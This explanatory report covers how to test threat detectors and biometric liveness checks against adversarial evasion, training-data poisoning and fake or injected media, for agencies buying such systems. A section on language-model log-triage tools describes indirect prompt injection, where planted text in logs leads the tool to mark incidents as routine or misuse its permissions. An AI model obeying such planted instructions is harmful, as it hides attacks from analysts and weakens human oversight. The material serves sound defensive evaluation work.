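An ordinary test of a threat detector measures how often it catches attacks whose makers did not try to evade it. But an attacker who expects a detector can alter the malware or traffic and try again. An *evasion attack* alters an input so that a trained system misclassifies it, while a *poisoning attack* corrupts the data from which the system learns. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of the subject, classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen and by what the attacker wants, controls and knows.

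### Robustness as a worst case

Take a malicious file *x*, and let *S*(*x*) be the set of versions of it that an attacker could use, including the original. Let *D*(*x*′) be 1 if the detector raises an alarm on version *x*′ and 0 if it doesn't. Over *n* malicious files, the robust detection rate is:

(1/*n*) × Σᵢ min { *D*(*x*′) : *x*′ in *S*(*x*ᵢ) }

Because the formula takes the minimum, a file counts as detected only if the detector catches every version in the set. The attacker needs just one version that gets through. If the set contains only the original file, the formula gives the ordinary detection rate, and adding versions can lower the result but never raise it.

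A robustness figure is meaningful only with the set of changes the attacker is allowed to make. Suppose a detector catches 90 of 100 malicious files when they are unmodified, 85 if the attacker may rename things inside them, and 30 if the attacker may rewrite the code. All three are correct robust detection rates for the same detector under different sets of allowed changes.

Testers can't try every version of a malicious file, so they run an attack that searches for one the detector misses. If the search succeeds, it shows that the file can be altered to evade the detector, but a better search might succeed where this one fails. The detection rate measured under attack is therefore an upper limit on the robust detection rate for those files.

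### Changes to numbers and changes to traffic

Much of the research began with images, where the usual set contains every version that differs from the original by a small amount. Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025), in *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (network intrusion detection systems), write the attacker's problem this way:

maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) over *δ*, subject to ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*

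Here *x* is the list of numbers the model *f* receives, *y* is the correct label, and *δ* is the change to *x*. *L* measures how wrong the model's answer is, and *ε* is the largest change allowed. This works well for photographs, because any small change to the pixels produces another photograph, but it works badly for network traffic.

An intrusion detector often receives a summary of each connection. For example, the summary of a connection that carries ten packets and 5,000 bytes in two seconds lists a mean packet size of 500 bytes and a rate of 2,500 bytes a second. Lowering only the mean by 1% produces a summary that no real connection could have. An attacker who pads every packet by 50 bytes raises the mean to 550 bytes, but also raises the total to 5,500 bytes and the rate to 2,750 bytes a second.

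Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call such by-products *side-effect features*. They distinguish the *feature space*, the numbers a model receives, from the *problem space*, the real programs or traffic behind those numbers. With software, there is generally no way to work backwards from a list of numbers to a program that has them, so a realistic attack has to search among real programs. They set out four constraints that the designer of such an attack should state:

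- which changes the attacker can make automatically, such as adding code but not removing it;
- which behaviour has to survive, as checked by running the same tests on both versions;
- whether the result would look plausible to a person who inspected it;
- which routine processing the change has to withstand, such as a step that strips out unused code.

Under these constraints, the set of small numerical changes includes impossible records, which make a detector look weaker than it is. It also leaves out large changes that an attacker can easily make, and this makes the detector look stronger than it is. Malware can change this much because it does not have to resemble its previous version, whereas a doctored photograph may have to look like the original.

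Evasion remains practical despite the constraints. Pierazzi and colleagues worked with a dataset of 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, and used a technique for transplanting code between programs to generate thousands of realistic malicious apps. The malicious apps evaded DREBIN, a leading malware classifier of the time, and a version of it hardened against evasion. Each one took a few minutes on average to generate.

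### Running a sound evaluation

The tester should write down the threat model first, because it determines the set *S*(*x*). Ennaji and colleagues list five factors that make a test of an intrusion detector realistic or unrealistic:

- how much of the training data the attacker has;
- whether the altered traffic keeps the natural relationships between features;
- how many responses the attacker can get from the detector;
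- whether the attacker alters the raw traffic or only its summary;
- how much the attacker knows about the model.

The tester should also fix the threshold at the setting the agency will use. Otherwise a vendor could make a product look robust by letting it raise more false alarms.

Tests differ in how much access the simulated attacker has. In a *white-box* test, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its defences. In a *black-box* test, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the resulting scores or decisions. In a *transfer* test, the attacker builds a substitute model, finds alterations that fool it, and tries them on the real detector. Many white-box attacks use *gradients*, which show how a small change to each feature would affect the model's error.

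A good evaluation uses more than one kind of attack, because a defence that stops gradient attacks may not stop others. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that some defences worked only by stopping standard attacks from getting useful gradients. They adapted their attacks and got around seven of the nine defences they examined from one leading conference. Vassilev and colleagues describe two similar exercises, which defeated 13 other defences and ten methods of detecting altered inputs. A vendor's report that its product withstood a list of well-known attacks is therefore weak evidence of robustness. The tester needs to know how the defence works and design an attack for it.

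Some alterations get past a detector only by breaking the malware. If 600 of 1,000 altered samples pass but 450 of those no longer run, the attack has succeeded 150 times, and a reported success rate of 60% would be four times the true rate of 15%. For a network attack, the tester should send the altered traffic to a target machine and confirm that the attack still works.

The report should also relate an attack's success to the effort it required. In *SoK*, a review of how researchers evaluate black-box attacks, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2024) call for assessments that account for an attack's running time. Published success rates can also be misleading. Studies of image classifiers have reported success above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that such attacks were less effective in direct trials on commercial cloud services than research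 papers had suggested.

Querying a network detector is especially risky for an attacker because each failed attempt may raise an alarm. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of evading detection, the attacker will set off nine alarms on average before the first success. A malware author can often avoid this risk by buying the malware detector and testing against it in private.

A useful report might include a table like this one, with invented figures for a detector whose threshold gives a 0.1% false positive rate:

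| What the attacker may do for each malicious file | Share still detected |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 95% |
| Make 10 changes blindly | 88% |
| Make 100 attempts, seeing only the decisions | 70% |
| Make 1,000 attempts, seeing the scores | 45% |
| Use full knowledge of the model and a day of computing | 10% |

An agency worried about ordinary criminals could plan around the second or third row, but one that expects a foreign intelligence service to obtain a copy of the product should plan around the last row.

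### Two intrusion-detection studies from 2026

Raj and colleagues tested three detectors on 1.2 million flows from internet-connected devices, covering eleven types of attack. One detector was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The other two were neural networks, which they call a CNN and an LSTM. They used two standard gradient attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes the features in a single step, while projected gradient descent (PGD) used 40 smaller steps in this test. In the table, *ε* is the largest change to any feature, measured in standard deviations.

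| Attack | CNN accuracy | LSTM accuracy | Random forest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 99.4% | 99.98% |
| FGSM, *ε* = 0.01 | 95.5% | 85.0% | 26.8% |
| PGD, *ε* = 0.01 | 85.4% | 68.6% | 26.9% |
| FGSM, *ε* = 0.1 | 49.5% | 51.3% | 26.6% |
| PGD, *ε* = 0.1 | 28.7% | 29.6% | 28.0% |

Raj and colleagues conclude that detectors that are more accurate on ordinary traffic are less robust. They attribute the random forest's collapse to its trees, which split each feature at a threshold that a tiny change can cross. They recommend CNNs for deployed intrusion detectors.

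The evidence for an inverse relationship between accuracy and robustness is weak. Three models would fall into exactly reversed order by chance one time in six, and the order holds only for the smallest changes. At *ε* = 0.05 and 0.1, the LSTM did slightly better than the less accurate CNN under both attacks. The experiment also does not support recommending CNNs in general, because the model labeled a CNN is a stack of fully connected layers with no convolutions.

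The forest's collapse may also come from its use of features that included each flow's identifier and timestamp. If timestamps revealed the type of attack, as they did in the dataset that Roy and Minu audited, the forest could have reached 99.98% partly by learning when each attack happened. With a standard deviation of one day, a change of *ε* = 0.01 would move a timestamp by about 14 minutes, perhaps enough to place a flow in the period of a different attack, but a real intruder can't alter the time that the agency's own sensor records.

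Accuracy was also a poor measure. The detectors had to classify attacks by type, so mistaking one kind of scan for another counted as an error, although it would still have raised an alarm. The test also altered harmless flows, most of which an intruder doesn't control. The forest's accuracy under attack was about 27%, which is what a detector would score by labelling every flow harmless. But Raj and colleagues also report that the forest failed on harmless traffic, so it isn't clear how many attacks it missed.

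Robustness varied greatly between types of attack. Raj and colleagues report that F1 scores fell by up to 78% for reconnaissance, in which an attacker scans for weaknesses, and by only 0.04% for brute-force password guessing. They don't tie either figure to a particular model or attack strength. They describe the two neural networks' losses on reconnaissance as moderate. The largest fall for these networks was on harmless traffic, where F1 dropped to around 0.2 at *ε* = 0.1. The two percentages are therefore a poor basis for an agency to decide which defences to strengthen.

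The other study tests a less informed attacker. Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, used eight methods to alter malicious flows until they fooled one neural network, then tried the same flows on 14 other detectors. The data came from a collection of several public datasets covering 20 categories of attack. Three of the methods transferred especially well, with median success rates between 82% and 88%.

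Alatawi gives two figures for the average share of altered attacks that got through, 41% in the abstract and 56% in the results. The published detection rates imply the higher one. They mix altered and unaltered attacks, but since Alatawi also gives the number of each, simple arithmetic separates them:

| Detector | Unaltered attacks detected | Altered attacks detected (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
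| LightGBM (decision trees built one after another) | 98% | 75% |
| Multilayer perceptron (a small neural network) | 91% | 68% |
| Random forest | 97% | 29% |
| Linear discriminant analysis (a simple statistical model) | 43% | 28% |
| The neural network that the attacks targeted | 92% | 18% |

LightGBM and the random forest both use decision trees and performed almost equally well on unaltered attacks, but LightGBM caught about two and a half times as many altered ones. This supports the claim that ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to robustness, but counts against the stronger claim that accuracy and robustness are inversely related. It also counts against the claim that decision trees are inherently brittle.

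Both studies altered numerical summaries of traffic without making their attacks obey the constraints of a network. Raj and colleagues first suggest that an attacker could plausibly achieve such changes, but later concede that all of their attacks would produce broken packets. Alatawi describes the work as a test of features, not of packets that could exist on a network. Alatawi's substitute model also learned from the same data as its targets, and Ennaji and colleagues say it is often unrealistic to assume that an attacker has the training data.

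The results therefore don't predict how many intrusions would get past these detectors in use, and are more useful for screening. If changes of a hundredth of a standard deviation ruin a detector's accuracy, the buyer should find out why, even if no attacker could make those exact changes.

### Whether real attackers would go to the trouble

Many practitioners doubt that gradient attacks matter outside the laboratory. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, examined a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. According to Vassilev and colleagues, among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 that attackers had altered to evade it with simple tricks such as cropping, masking or blurring images.

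The objection is stronger for intrusion detectors. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that outsiders can't see a deployed model's gradients, and that these systems aren't designed to answer outsiders' queries. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that attacks are impractical particularly against detectors that keep changing. An alteration that evades one version of a model may fail against the next.

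This is a good reason not to treat gradient tests as forecasts, but robustness testing still matters because attackers have simpler methods. According to *A No-Defense Defense*, the most practical attacks are blind changes that are trivial to generate and need no knowledge of the model and no queries. The evasive malware in EMBER2024 had already got past about 70 antivirus products. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who, instead of using gradients, makes random changes, keeps the best candidate and repeats. White-box tests are still worth running, since they can reveal a weakness that such an attacker might eventually find by luck.

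Another reply is that AI tools reduce the work of adapting an attack to a particular detector. Much of that work is altering a program, checking that it still works and trying again, and a coding assistant can do much of this. Pierazzi and colleagues had already automated the process in 2019, bringing it down to a few minutes per app. In 2025, Ennaji and colleagues presented a lightweight black-box attack that chooses which traffic features to alter with minimal contact with the detector. Neither result depends on an AI assistant, so they show only that attacks were already taking less work without one.

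To measure how much an AI assistant helps attackers evade a threat detector, a tester could give two equally skilled teams the same number of hours to try to evade it, with only one team using the assistant. The difference in how often the detector catches each team would be more informative than general predictions about AI and cybercrime.

*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) reports on a July 2022 workshop of specialists. Attacks on machine learning had until then mostly occurred in research settings, but the participants expected the risk to grow. An agency buying a detector for five years should assume that attackers' tools will improve during the contract.

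### Poisoned training data

Frequent retraining makes evasion harder, but it gives attackers more chances to influence what a detector learns. Vassilev and colleagues describe how attackers can influence malware classifiers by submitting files to threat intelligence platforms, where antivirus signatures or other outside methods supply the labels. The attackers then control some of the training files, though not the labels. Industrial plants have a similar problem because operators often retrain detectors as equipment gradually changes. During retraining, an attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors so that a later attack looks normal.

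Some poisoning worsens the detector's overall performance, and ordinary performance measures usually reveal it. *Targeted poisoning* affects only a few chosen inputs, and *backdoor poisoning* teaches the detector to pass anything that contains a hidden pattern, called a trigger. Both can be nearly invisible in an ordinary test. If one of 10,000 malicious test files contains the trigger and the detector misses it, the detection rate falls by only 0.01 percentage points.

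To measure the risk, a tester can train several copies of the detector with different shares of corrupted data, starting from none. For each copy, the report should give:

- the detection rate on ordinary threats;
- the false positive rate;
- the detection rate on the threats that the simulated attacker wanted to protect.

The results show how much of the training data an attacker would need to control. The agency can compare this with how much outsiders actually supply. If the detector learns continuously, the tester should also record how soon the poisoned data takes effect and how long staff need to notice the problem and restore an earlier version of the detector.

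Filtering out suspicious training data helps most when the attacker has corrupted a lot of it. Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which some filters failed against backdoors in malware classifiers, where every training file was correctly labeled. They also cite an intrusion detector designed on the assumption that poisoned data would stay below 2%. A tester should check how a detector performs when poisoning exceeds any such limit.

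Searching a finished model for backdoors requires some assumption about the attack, because without one a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. An agency that buys a trained detector therefore also needs records of where the training data came from and who could change it.

### Instructions planted in logs

A security tool that uses a language model to read logs and sort alerts has a different weakness. Logs contain text written by outsiders, including file names, web requests and email subjects. An attacker can put instructions in that text, such as to treat the event as routine maintenance, and the model may follow them. Vassilev and colleagues call this *indirect prompt injection*. They discuss language-model systems in general, and describe attacks that make a model disclose private data or misuse the software tools it controls.

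A tester can run the same recorded incidents through the tool with and without planted text and compare how many the tool escalates to an analyst. If it escalates 95% of incidents without the text and 70% with it, an attacker can hide about a quarter of the incidents that analysts would otherwise see. Because a language model may respond differently to the same input, the tester should repeat each case and report how often an attacker would succeed within a realistic number of tries.

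Testers should vary the wording and position of the planted text, and revise it after learning how the tool's defenses work. They also need harmless logs that contain commands, since administrators' scripts often include them. A tool that treats every command as an attack would pass the injection test but overwhelm analysts with false alarms.

Vassilev and colleagues state that current mitigations don't offer full protection, and suggest that designers assume injection is possible. Testers should therefore also measure the damage a successful injection can do. It might only delay an analyst if the tool can do no more than reorder alerts, but an attacker may be able to close alerts or alter firewall rules if the tool has those permissions. An agency can limit the harm with a fixed rule, outside the model's control, that sends the most serious alerts to a person.

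### What the defences guarantee and cost

The main defences against evasion differ in what a buyer can conclude from them:

| Defence | Guarantee | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | None; resistance to attacks like those used in training | More computing, and usually lower accuracy on ordinary inputs |
| Ensemble of models | None | Several models to train and run |
| Randomised smoothing | For some inputs, no numerical change below a stated size alters the answer | Lower accuracy, and many runs of the model for each input |
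| Formal verification | Proof that no change in a defined set alters the answer | Heavy computing, and difficulty with large models |

*Adversarial training* adds altered inputs, with their correct labels, to the training data. In the notation above, the developer looks for the model settings *θ* that minimise the average error after the worst permitted change:

min over *θ* of the average of [ max over ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε* of *L*(*f*_θ(*x* + *δ*), *y*) ]

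During adversarial training, the developer can only approximate the worst-case input by running an attack, so a different or stronger attack may still succeed. In Alatawi's experiments, adversarial training reduced the average success rate of altered attacks from 56% to 25%. The success rate of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) fell to 3%, but two other methods still succeeded 44% and 39% of the time.

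Combining models didn't help on its own. Alatawi's three ordinary ensembles missed between 52% and 60% of altered attacks, about the same share as the average single model. They missed 98% of the attacks altered using projected gradient descent (PGD). When most models in an ensemble share a weakness, they can outvote the few that don't.

An ensemble with adversarial training did far better, letting through only 3%. But its training data included examples made by the same eight methods used in the test, labelled as a separate "adversarial" class. A second model could then identify the method behind an altered flow with 97% accuracy, and was almost perfect for four of the methods. The altered flows evidently contained recognisable traces of the software that made them. The ensemble may have learned those traces, in which case an attacker using another method would have a much better chance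 of evading it. Alatawi claims robustness only for the attacks tested.

*Randomised smoothing* adds random noise to an input many times, runs the model on each noisy copy and takes the most common answer. If that answer wins by a large enough margin, it is guaranteed to stay the same for any input within a certain distance of the original. *Formal verification* analyses the network's calculations to prove that no input in a defined set changes the answer.

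Both guarantees cover only the set the developer chose. A certificate for small numerical changes gives no protection against an attacker who doubles the number of packets in a connection. Buyers should also check what a vendor means by "certified". Raj and colleagues list a "CLEVER score" among their certified robustness metrics. CLEVER normally estimates the smallest change that would alter a model's answer, but their formula is the average distance between flows of the same type. It doesn't involve the detector, so it can't measure its robustness.

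Vassilev and colleagues regard the trade-off between robustness and accuracy as inherent in current defences, and note that most defences are supported by experiments rather than proofs. They still recommend adversarial testing before deployment, because blocking the easier attacks can mean that an attack takes more effort than many attackers can or will spend. For high-stakes uses, they suggest that organisations may also need other measures.

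*A No-Defense Defense* goes further and argues that for intrusion detectors, the drawbacks of most defences against gradient attacks outweigh their benefits. That seems right for defences that stop only impossible packets. Adversarial training on altered traffic that still works would be easier to justify, because it prepares the detector for changes attackers can make.

A serious weakness may not have a quick fix. Musser and colleagues note that repairing a model can require expensive retraining, may make it worse on ordinary inputs, and is sometimes not feasible. Before signing a contract, an agency can report a working evasion to the vendor and time the repair. It should then measure the detection and false positive rates again, because a hurried fix could make the detector miss other attacks or raise more false alarms.

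## Testing biometric systems with fake faces and fingerprints

Someone attacking a face check may need only a photo from social media, whereas evading a malware detector takes some programming. The false match rate (FMR) doesn't measure how often such presentation attacks succeed, because testers measure it with zero-effort impostors, who present their own faces. An attacker with a good photo presents the account holder's face, which the matcher is supposed to accept. A better matcher can be more vulnerable, since software that recognizes faces in poor lighting and at odd angles may also recognize one on a creased printout.

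Biometric systems defend against fakes with presentation attack detection (PAD), which looks for signs such as the texture of paper, the glare of a screen or a lack of depth. CITeR (2025), a US research centre for identification technology, distinguishes three approaches. A system can examine the face or finger without provoking a response. It can provoke an involuntary response, for example by shining random colours of light. It can also ask the person to do something unpredictable, such as blink at a given moment or say random words. Vendors tend to call a system passive if the user doesn't have to do anything and active otherwise, but ISO's standards don't define active PAD.

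### Three error rates

ISO/IEC 30107-3 is the international standard for testing presentation attack detection (PAD). To illustrate its main measures with invented numbers, suppose a laboratory presents 150 paper masks and 1,000 genuine faces to a system. The PAD software passes 30 of the masks as genuine and rejects 40 of the genuine faces. The matcher then accepts 21 of those 30 masks as the people they depict.

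- The *attack presentation classification error rate* (APCER) is the share of attacks that the PAD software classifies as genuine, here 30 of 150, or 20%.
- The *bona fide presentation classification error rate* (BPCER) is the share of genuine presentations that it classifies as attacks, here 40 of 1,000, or 4%.
- The *impostor attack presentation accept rate* (IAPAR) is the share of impersonation attacks that the whole system accepts, here 21 of 150, or 14%.

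Of the three measures, the IAPAR is the closest to what an account holder cares about, but a low figure may only mean that the masks were poor likenesses. If the matcher had accepted three masks instead of 21, the IAPAR would have been 2% with the same PAD software. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for logging in without passwords, has laboratories check their fakes first. Its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) suggests, as one check, confirming that the fake matches the real person on a system with no PAD.

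PAD has the same trade-off as matching, so an APCER means little without the BPCER at the same threshold.

### Attack species and levels of effort

Testers group fakes into *species*. Fakes made by the same method from different people's faces or fingers are one species, as with paper masks of 15 people. The FIDO Alliance counts even photos from two printer models as separate species, and does the same for fingerprints cast from two gelatin recipes.

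The FIDO Alliance also sorts attacks into three levels by the time, skill and equipment they take and by how hard it is to obtain the victim's biometrics:

| Level | Time and skill | Fake face | Fake fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Under a day, no expertise | Printed photo, photo on a phone screen, or cheap deepfake video made from one photo | Printout of a fingerprint left on a surface |
| B | Under a week, some proficiency | Paper mask, or real video of the person on a screen | Gelatin or silicone cast |
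| C | Over a week, expert | Silicone or theatrical mask | 3D-printed finger, or a model that imitates sweat or veins |

An attack moves up a level if it needs more of any one of these things. A video attack belongs to Level B because a video of a particular person is harder to obtain than a photo, even though showing it to a camera is no harder. The deepfakes in the table are videos that the attacker plays in front of the camera. PAD tests don't cover injection attacks, which bypass the camera.

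A test should report the result for the species of fake that the system accepts most often. Suppose a laboratory tries 14 species equally often, and the system accepts 60% of the paper masks and nothing else. The average is 4.3%, but an attacker who learns that the masks work will succeed 60% of the time. The average also depends on which species the laboratory chooses, since adding a few more brands of printer would lower it without making the system any safer. Biometric iTC, a group that writes security evaluation methods for biometric products, requires that the IAPAR not exceed the limit "in any case" for a product to pass its tests.

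### What the federal limit allows

In the login rules, Temoshok and colleagues require presentation attack detection (PAD) for face recognition and recommend it for irises and fingerprints. They also recommend that testing show an impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) below 7%, down from 10% in the previous edition. The main incentive to meet this optional limit is that systems meeting it are allowed twice as many failed attempts.

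Seven per cent is 700 times the maximum FMR of 1 in 10,000. A system that meets the recommendation can still let through one fake in 15. With adequate PAD, an attacker gets ten attempts before the enforced delays begin. If each had an independent 7% chance, the chance of at least one success would be:

1 − (1 − 0.07)¹⁰ ≈ 0.52, or 52%

Real attempts are not independent. If 7% of masks always worked and the rest never did, ten tries with the same mask would succeed only 7% of the time. But an attacker can change the lighting, the angle or the mask after each failure, or practise beforehand on another phone of the same model. The true figure could be well below the 52% expected from ten independent tries, or above it.

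The required physical authenticator makes more difference than any of this, because even a perfect mask is useless without the victim's phone or security key. If thieves stole 1,000 enrolled phones in a year and tried a fake on 50 of them, a 52% success rate would compromise about 26 accounts. A first identity check lacks this protection because the applicant has no registered authenticator yet. The attacker needs a convincing identity document instead, and can reuse the method with many stolen identities once one fake works.

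A laboratory needs only 42 attacks to support a claim that a system accepts less than 7% of fakes. If the system accepts none of the 42, the laboratory can report with 95% confidence that it meets the limit, because a system that accepted 7% would have just under a 5% chance (0.93⁴²) of rejecting them all. The result applies only to the species of fake tested, so no number of paper masks can support a claim about silicone ones. If the laboratory spread the 42 attacks over 14 species, each would get three, and a species that beat the system 63% of the time would still have a 5% chance of failing all three times.

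### A laboratory certification test

The FIDO Alliance certifies biometric components for logging in, and face verification products for remote identity checks. In both programmes, an accredited laboratory runs the PAD test in the same way:

1. The laboratory enrols 15 people of varied age and sex.
2. It chooses six Level A and eight Level B species, including four from Level B that it tailors to the product's technology.
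3. It makes one fake of each species for each person, 210 in all.
4. It presents each fake in ten transactions, which gives 150 per species and 2,100 in total.

A transaction may include several attempts, so an accept rate of 7% per transaction is stricter than 7% per attempt. If the system fails to capture the fake, the laboratory counts that as a successful defence because the attacker hasn't got in.

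The maximum IAPAR for a login component depends on its certification level. The higher levels allow 7%, or ten acceptances out of 150 for each species, and the lower levels allow 15%, or 22 acceptances. An agency that wants to follow the federal recommendation therefore has to check which level a product reached. Face verification products must stay within 7% for every species and 4% overall. The overall limit is stricter, because a product that accepted ten fakes of every species would have 140 acceptances, and the maximum is 84.

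A product whose true rate is exactly 7% has only about an even chance of passing on any one species, and would almost certainly fail on at least one of the 14, so the FIDO Alliance expects vendors to aim well below the limit. But passing doesn't prove that the true rate is below 7%. Ten acceptances in 150 independent trials are compatible with a rate of about 11%, and the trials aren't independent, because the laboratory uses each fake ten times. A system that always accepted one person's mask and never accepted masks of the other 14 people would record ten acceptances and pass, even though an attacker with a mask of that one person would get in every time.

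The test also leaves out Level C, which includes silicone masks, so a certified face matcher may never have been tested against one. The laboratory gives the vendor its recipes and materials well in advance, which lets the vendor train its software on the same kinds of fake, so the test may overstate how well a product would handle unfamiliar ones. Only the vendor may release the report to outsiders, so an agency that wants the figures for each kind of fake has to ask the vendor for them.

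### The Remote Identity Validation Rally

DHS's Rally shows much more variation across the market than a list of certified products does. The Maryland Test Facility, which runs the Rally for DHS, tested 18 systems in the PAD track in 2025 and published figures for each under an alias. Paravision (2026), one of the entrants, reports that the tests used 645 volunteers and three phone models, an iPhone, a Samsung and a Google Pixel. The testers used three classes of attack that broadly resemble the FIDO Alliance's levels. Class A covers printouts and screen replays, Class B covers masks and cut-out photos, and Class C covers fakes that need specialised hardware or more money.

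DHS set a threshold for acceptable performance on each measure, and a more demanding goal. The BPCER threshold was 5%. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reported how the systems did:

| | Active systems (6) | Passive systems (12) |
|---|---|---|
| Met the threshold for rejecting genuine users (BPCER) | 2 | 8 |
| Met the threshold for accepting attacks (APCER) | 3 | 1 |
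| Met every threshold | 1 | 1 |

Only two of the 18 systems met every threshold, one from IDEMIA Public Security and one from Paravision. These are the results for four systems whose makers have revealed their aliases:

| System | Type | BPCER | APCER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identy.io (A2) | Active | 6% | 0% |
| IDEMIA Public Security (A5) | Active | 4.8% | 3.3% |
| Paravision (P9) | Passive | 0.5% | 1.7% |
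| Incode (P1) | Passive | Under 5% | About 14% |

The last APCER is an estimate. Incode says it had the second-lowest APCER of the passive systems but doesn't give the figure, and Paravision says the next-best passive system's APCER was eight times its own 1.7%. The other ten passive systems had higher APCERs.

The active and passive halves of the track are not directly comparable. Volunteers used the active systems live, from start to finish, while the passive systems processed images that the testers had already captured, so trouble with the camera or the instructions could count against only the active systems. Paravision describes its system as about ten times faster than the best active one, but this compares the 2.3 seconds its software took to run with the 23 seconds a person took to complete the active check.

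The label "active" can also be misleading. A2 was in the active group, but *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (Identy.io, 2026) describes it as requiring no gestures or other user actions. A2's BPCER was 3.4% on Android phones and about 6% on iPhones, so it met the threshold on Android and narrowly missed it on iPhones.

As with MITRE's evaluations, each company could find a result to advertise. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) claimed "unmatched spoof resistance", though Identy.io's system accepted no attacks and Paravision's had about half IDEMIA's APCER. IDEMIA refined the announcement's language about PAD a week later but kept the phrase. Paravision announced that it had outperformed the "best-performing active system" in both security and user experience. It did outperform IDEMIA's system, the only active one to meet every threshold, but Identy.io's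 did better against attacks. Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* credits Identy.io with three of the four goals, and no other entrant with more than one.

Aware's active system blocked every attack in Classes A and B, and its passive system blocked every attack in Class C, according to Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track*. The passive system still did not meet the APCER threshold, so the attacks it failed to block must have come from the cheaper classes. More expensive fakes are not necessarily harder to detect, and a laboratory that tested only the most elaborate masks could miss a weakness to printouts.

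### False alarms and older users

Liveness checks have the same base-rate problem as intrusion detectors. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 presents a fake. Among a million applicants, a system with IDEMIA's error rates would catch about 967 of the 1,000 fakes but also reject about 48,000 genuine people, so only 2% of its rejections would be correct. With Paravision's error rates, the share would be about 16%. An agency should therefore offer people who fail a liveness check another way to prove their identity, and shouldn't treat the failure as evidence of fraud.

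Those false alarms may be more common among older people. An earlier DHS exercise, the Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration, tested six active and 15 passive systems. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* reported that active systems wrongly rejected 9% of people aged 18 to 45 and 20% of those aged 46 and over. Paravision reports that some active systems in the Rally also had higher error rates among older users. The federal login rules would not prevent this because their requirement for all demographic groups covers false matches but not liveness errors, which is a serious omission for a pensions agency.

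The demonstration also found large differences between products. One system missed 88% of screen and printout attacks, while the median was 2%. Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* gives BPCERs of 3.5% to 58.6% for the active systems, none of which met DHS's 3% benchmark. These results partly reflect how DHS counted errors, because it treated a failure to respond to a genuine user as an error but did not count a failure to respond to a fake as a missed attack. A system that often gave no answer would therefore score well on security but poorly on usability.

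### Why certified products vary so widely

A certificate shows that a product passed one laboratory's test, and tests differ between laboratories. Paravision's *Making Sense of DHS RIVR PAD in a World of iBeta* explains that the ISO 30107 standard defines no attack levels or pass marks. iBeta, an accredited US laboratory whose certificates are common in the industry, therefore sets its own. It requires an APCER (the share of attacks accepted as genuine) of 0% but often allows a BPCER (the share of genuine attempts rejected as attacks) of up to 15%, and it publishes only the names of products that pass.

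Such a test can set a strict limit on successful attacks and still fail to separate good products from mediocre ones. A vendor can achieve a 0% attack success rate by setting a threshold that rejects one genuine user in eight, too many for most public services. If the vendor then relaxes the threshold for customers, some of the fakes that failed in the laboratory may get through. The FIDO Alliance makes this harder by fixing one threshold for the whole test and limiting false rejections to 5% or 7%, depending on the certificate.

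In iBeta tests, Paravision's and Identy.io's systems accepted no attacks and rejected no genuine users, Paravision's at Level 2 and Identy.io's at Levels 1 and 2. In the Rally, Paravision's system accepted some attacks and Identy.io's rejected some genuine users. The Rally used different volunteers, phones and fakes, so these results don't cast doubt on iBeta's measurements.

Paravision compares iBeta's role to that of a safety mark on a computer, which shows that the product meets a baseline but not whether it is better than its rivals. It sees no conflict of interest in vendors paying for the tests, because someone has to pay for them. This is a fair defence of the laboratory, but it doesn't help a buyer who takes the certificate as proof that a product will stop attacks. Because only passes are published, buyers also can't tell whether a product passed at the first attempt.

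In its reply, Incode points out that each APCER published from the Rally is the error rate for the worst attack subtype in the worst class. A product that blocked three subtypes completely and missed 13% of a fourth would have a published APCER of 13%. Incode therefore urges buyers to examine the results for every subtype. That is good advice, particularly for an agency that can rule out one kind of attack, for instance because a guard watches people use the camera. For an unsupervised check at home, the error rate for the worst subtype is the right headline figure because the attacker chooses which fake to use.

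Incode also notes that the Rally tested a fixed version of its software, and that two or three months later the company passed iBeta's Level 3 test, which uses hyper-realistic masks, with no errors. Software improves quickly, so a 2025 result may be unfair to a product on sale in late 2026. But Aware's results suggest that a system that blocks elaborate masks may still miss simpler fakes. Retesting the new version with the subtype that beat the old one would show whether Incode had corrected the weakness.

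## Testing against injected, forged and altered images

A perfect score in presentation attack detection (PAD) tests with masks and printouts is weak evidence that a system can withstand an injection attack, in which the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds forged media into the system.

### From the camera to the server

In a remote identity check, the operating system of the applicant's phone or laptop passes the selfie and the photo of the licence to an app or web page, which sends them to the provider's server for the document, liveness and matching checks.

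An attacker can insert forged media on the device or on the way to the server. One method is a *virtual camera*, a program that other programs treat as a webcam but that supplies pictures from a file. An attacker can also run the provider's app on an emulator (software that imitates a phone) or a jailbroken phone (one whose owner has removed the manufacturer's restrictions) and change what the app receives. Encrypting the connection doesn't help much, since the attacker controls the device at one end of it.

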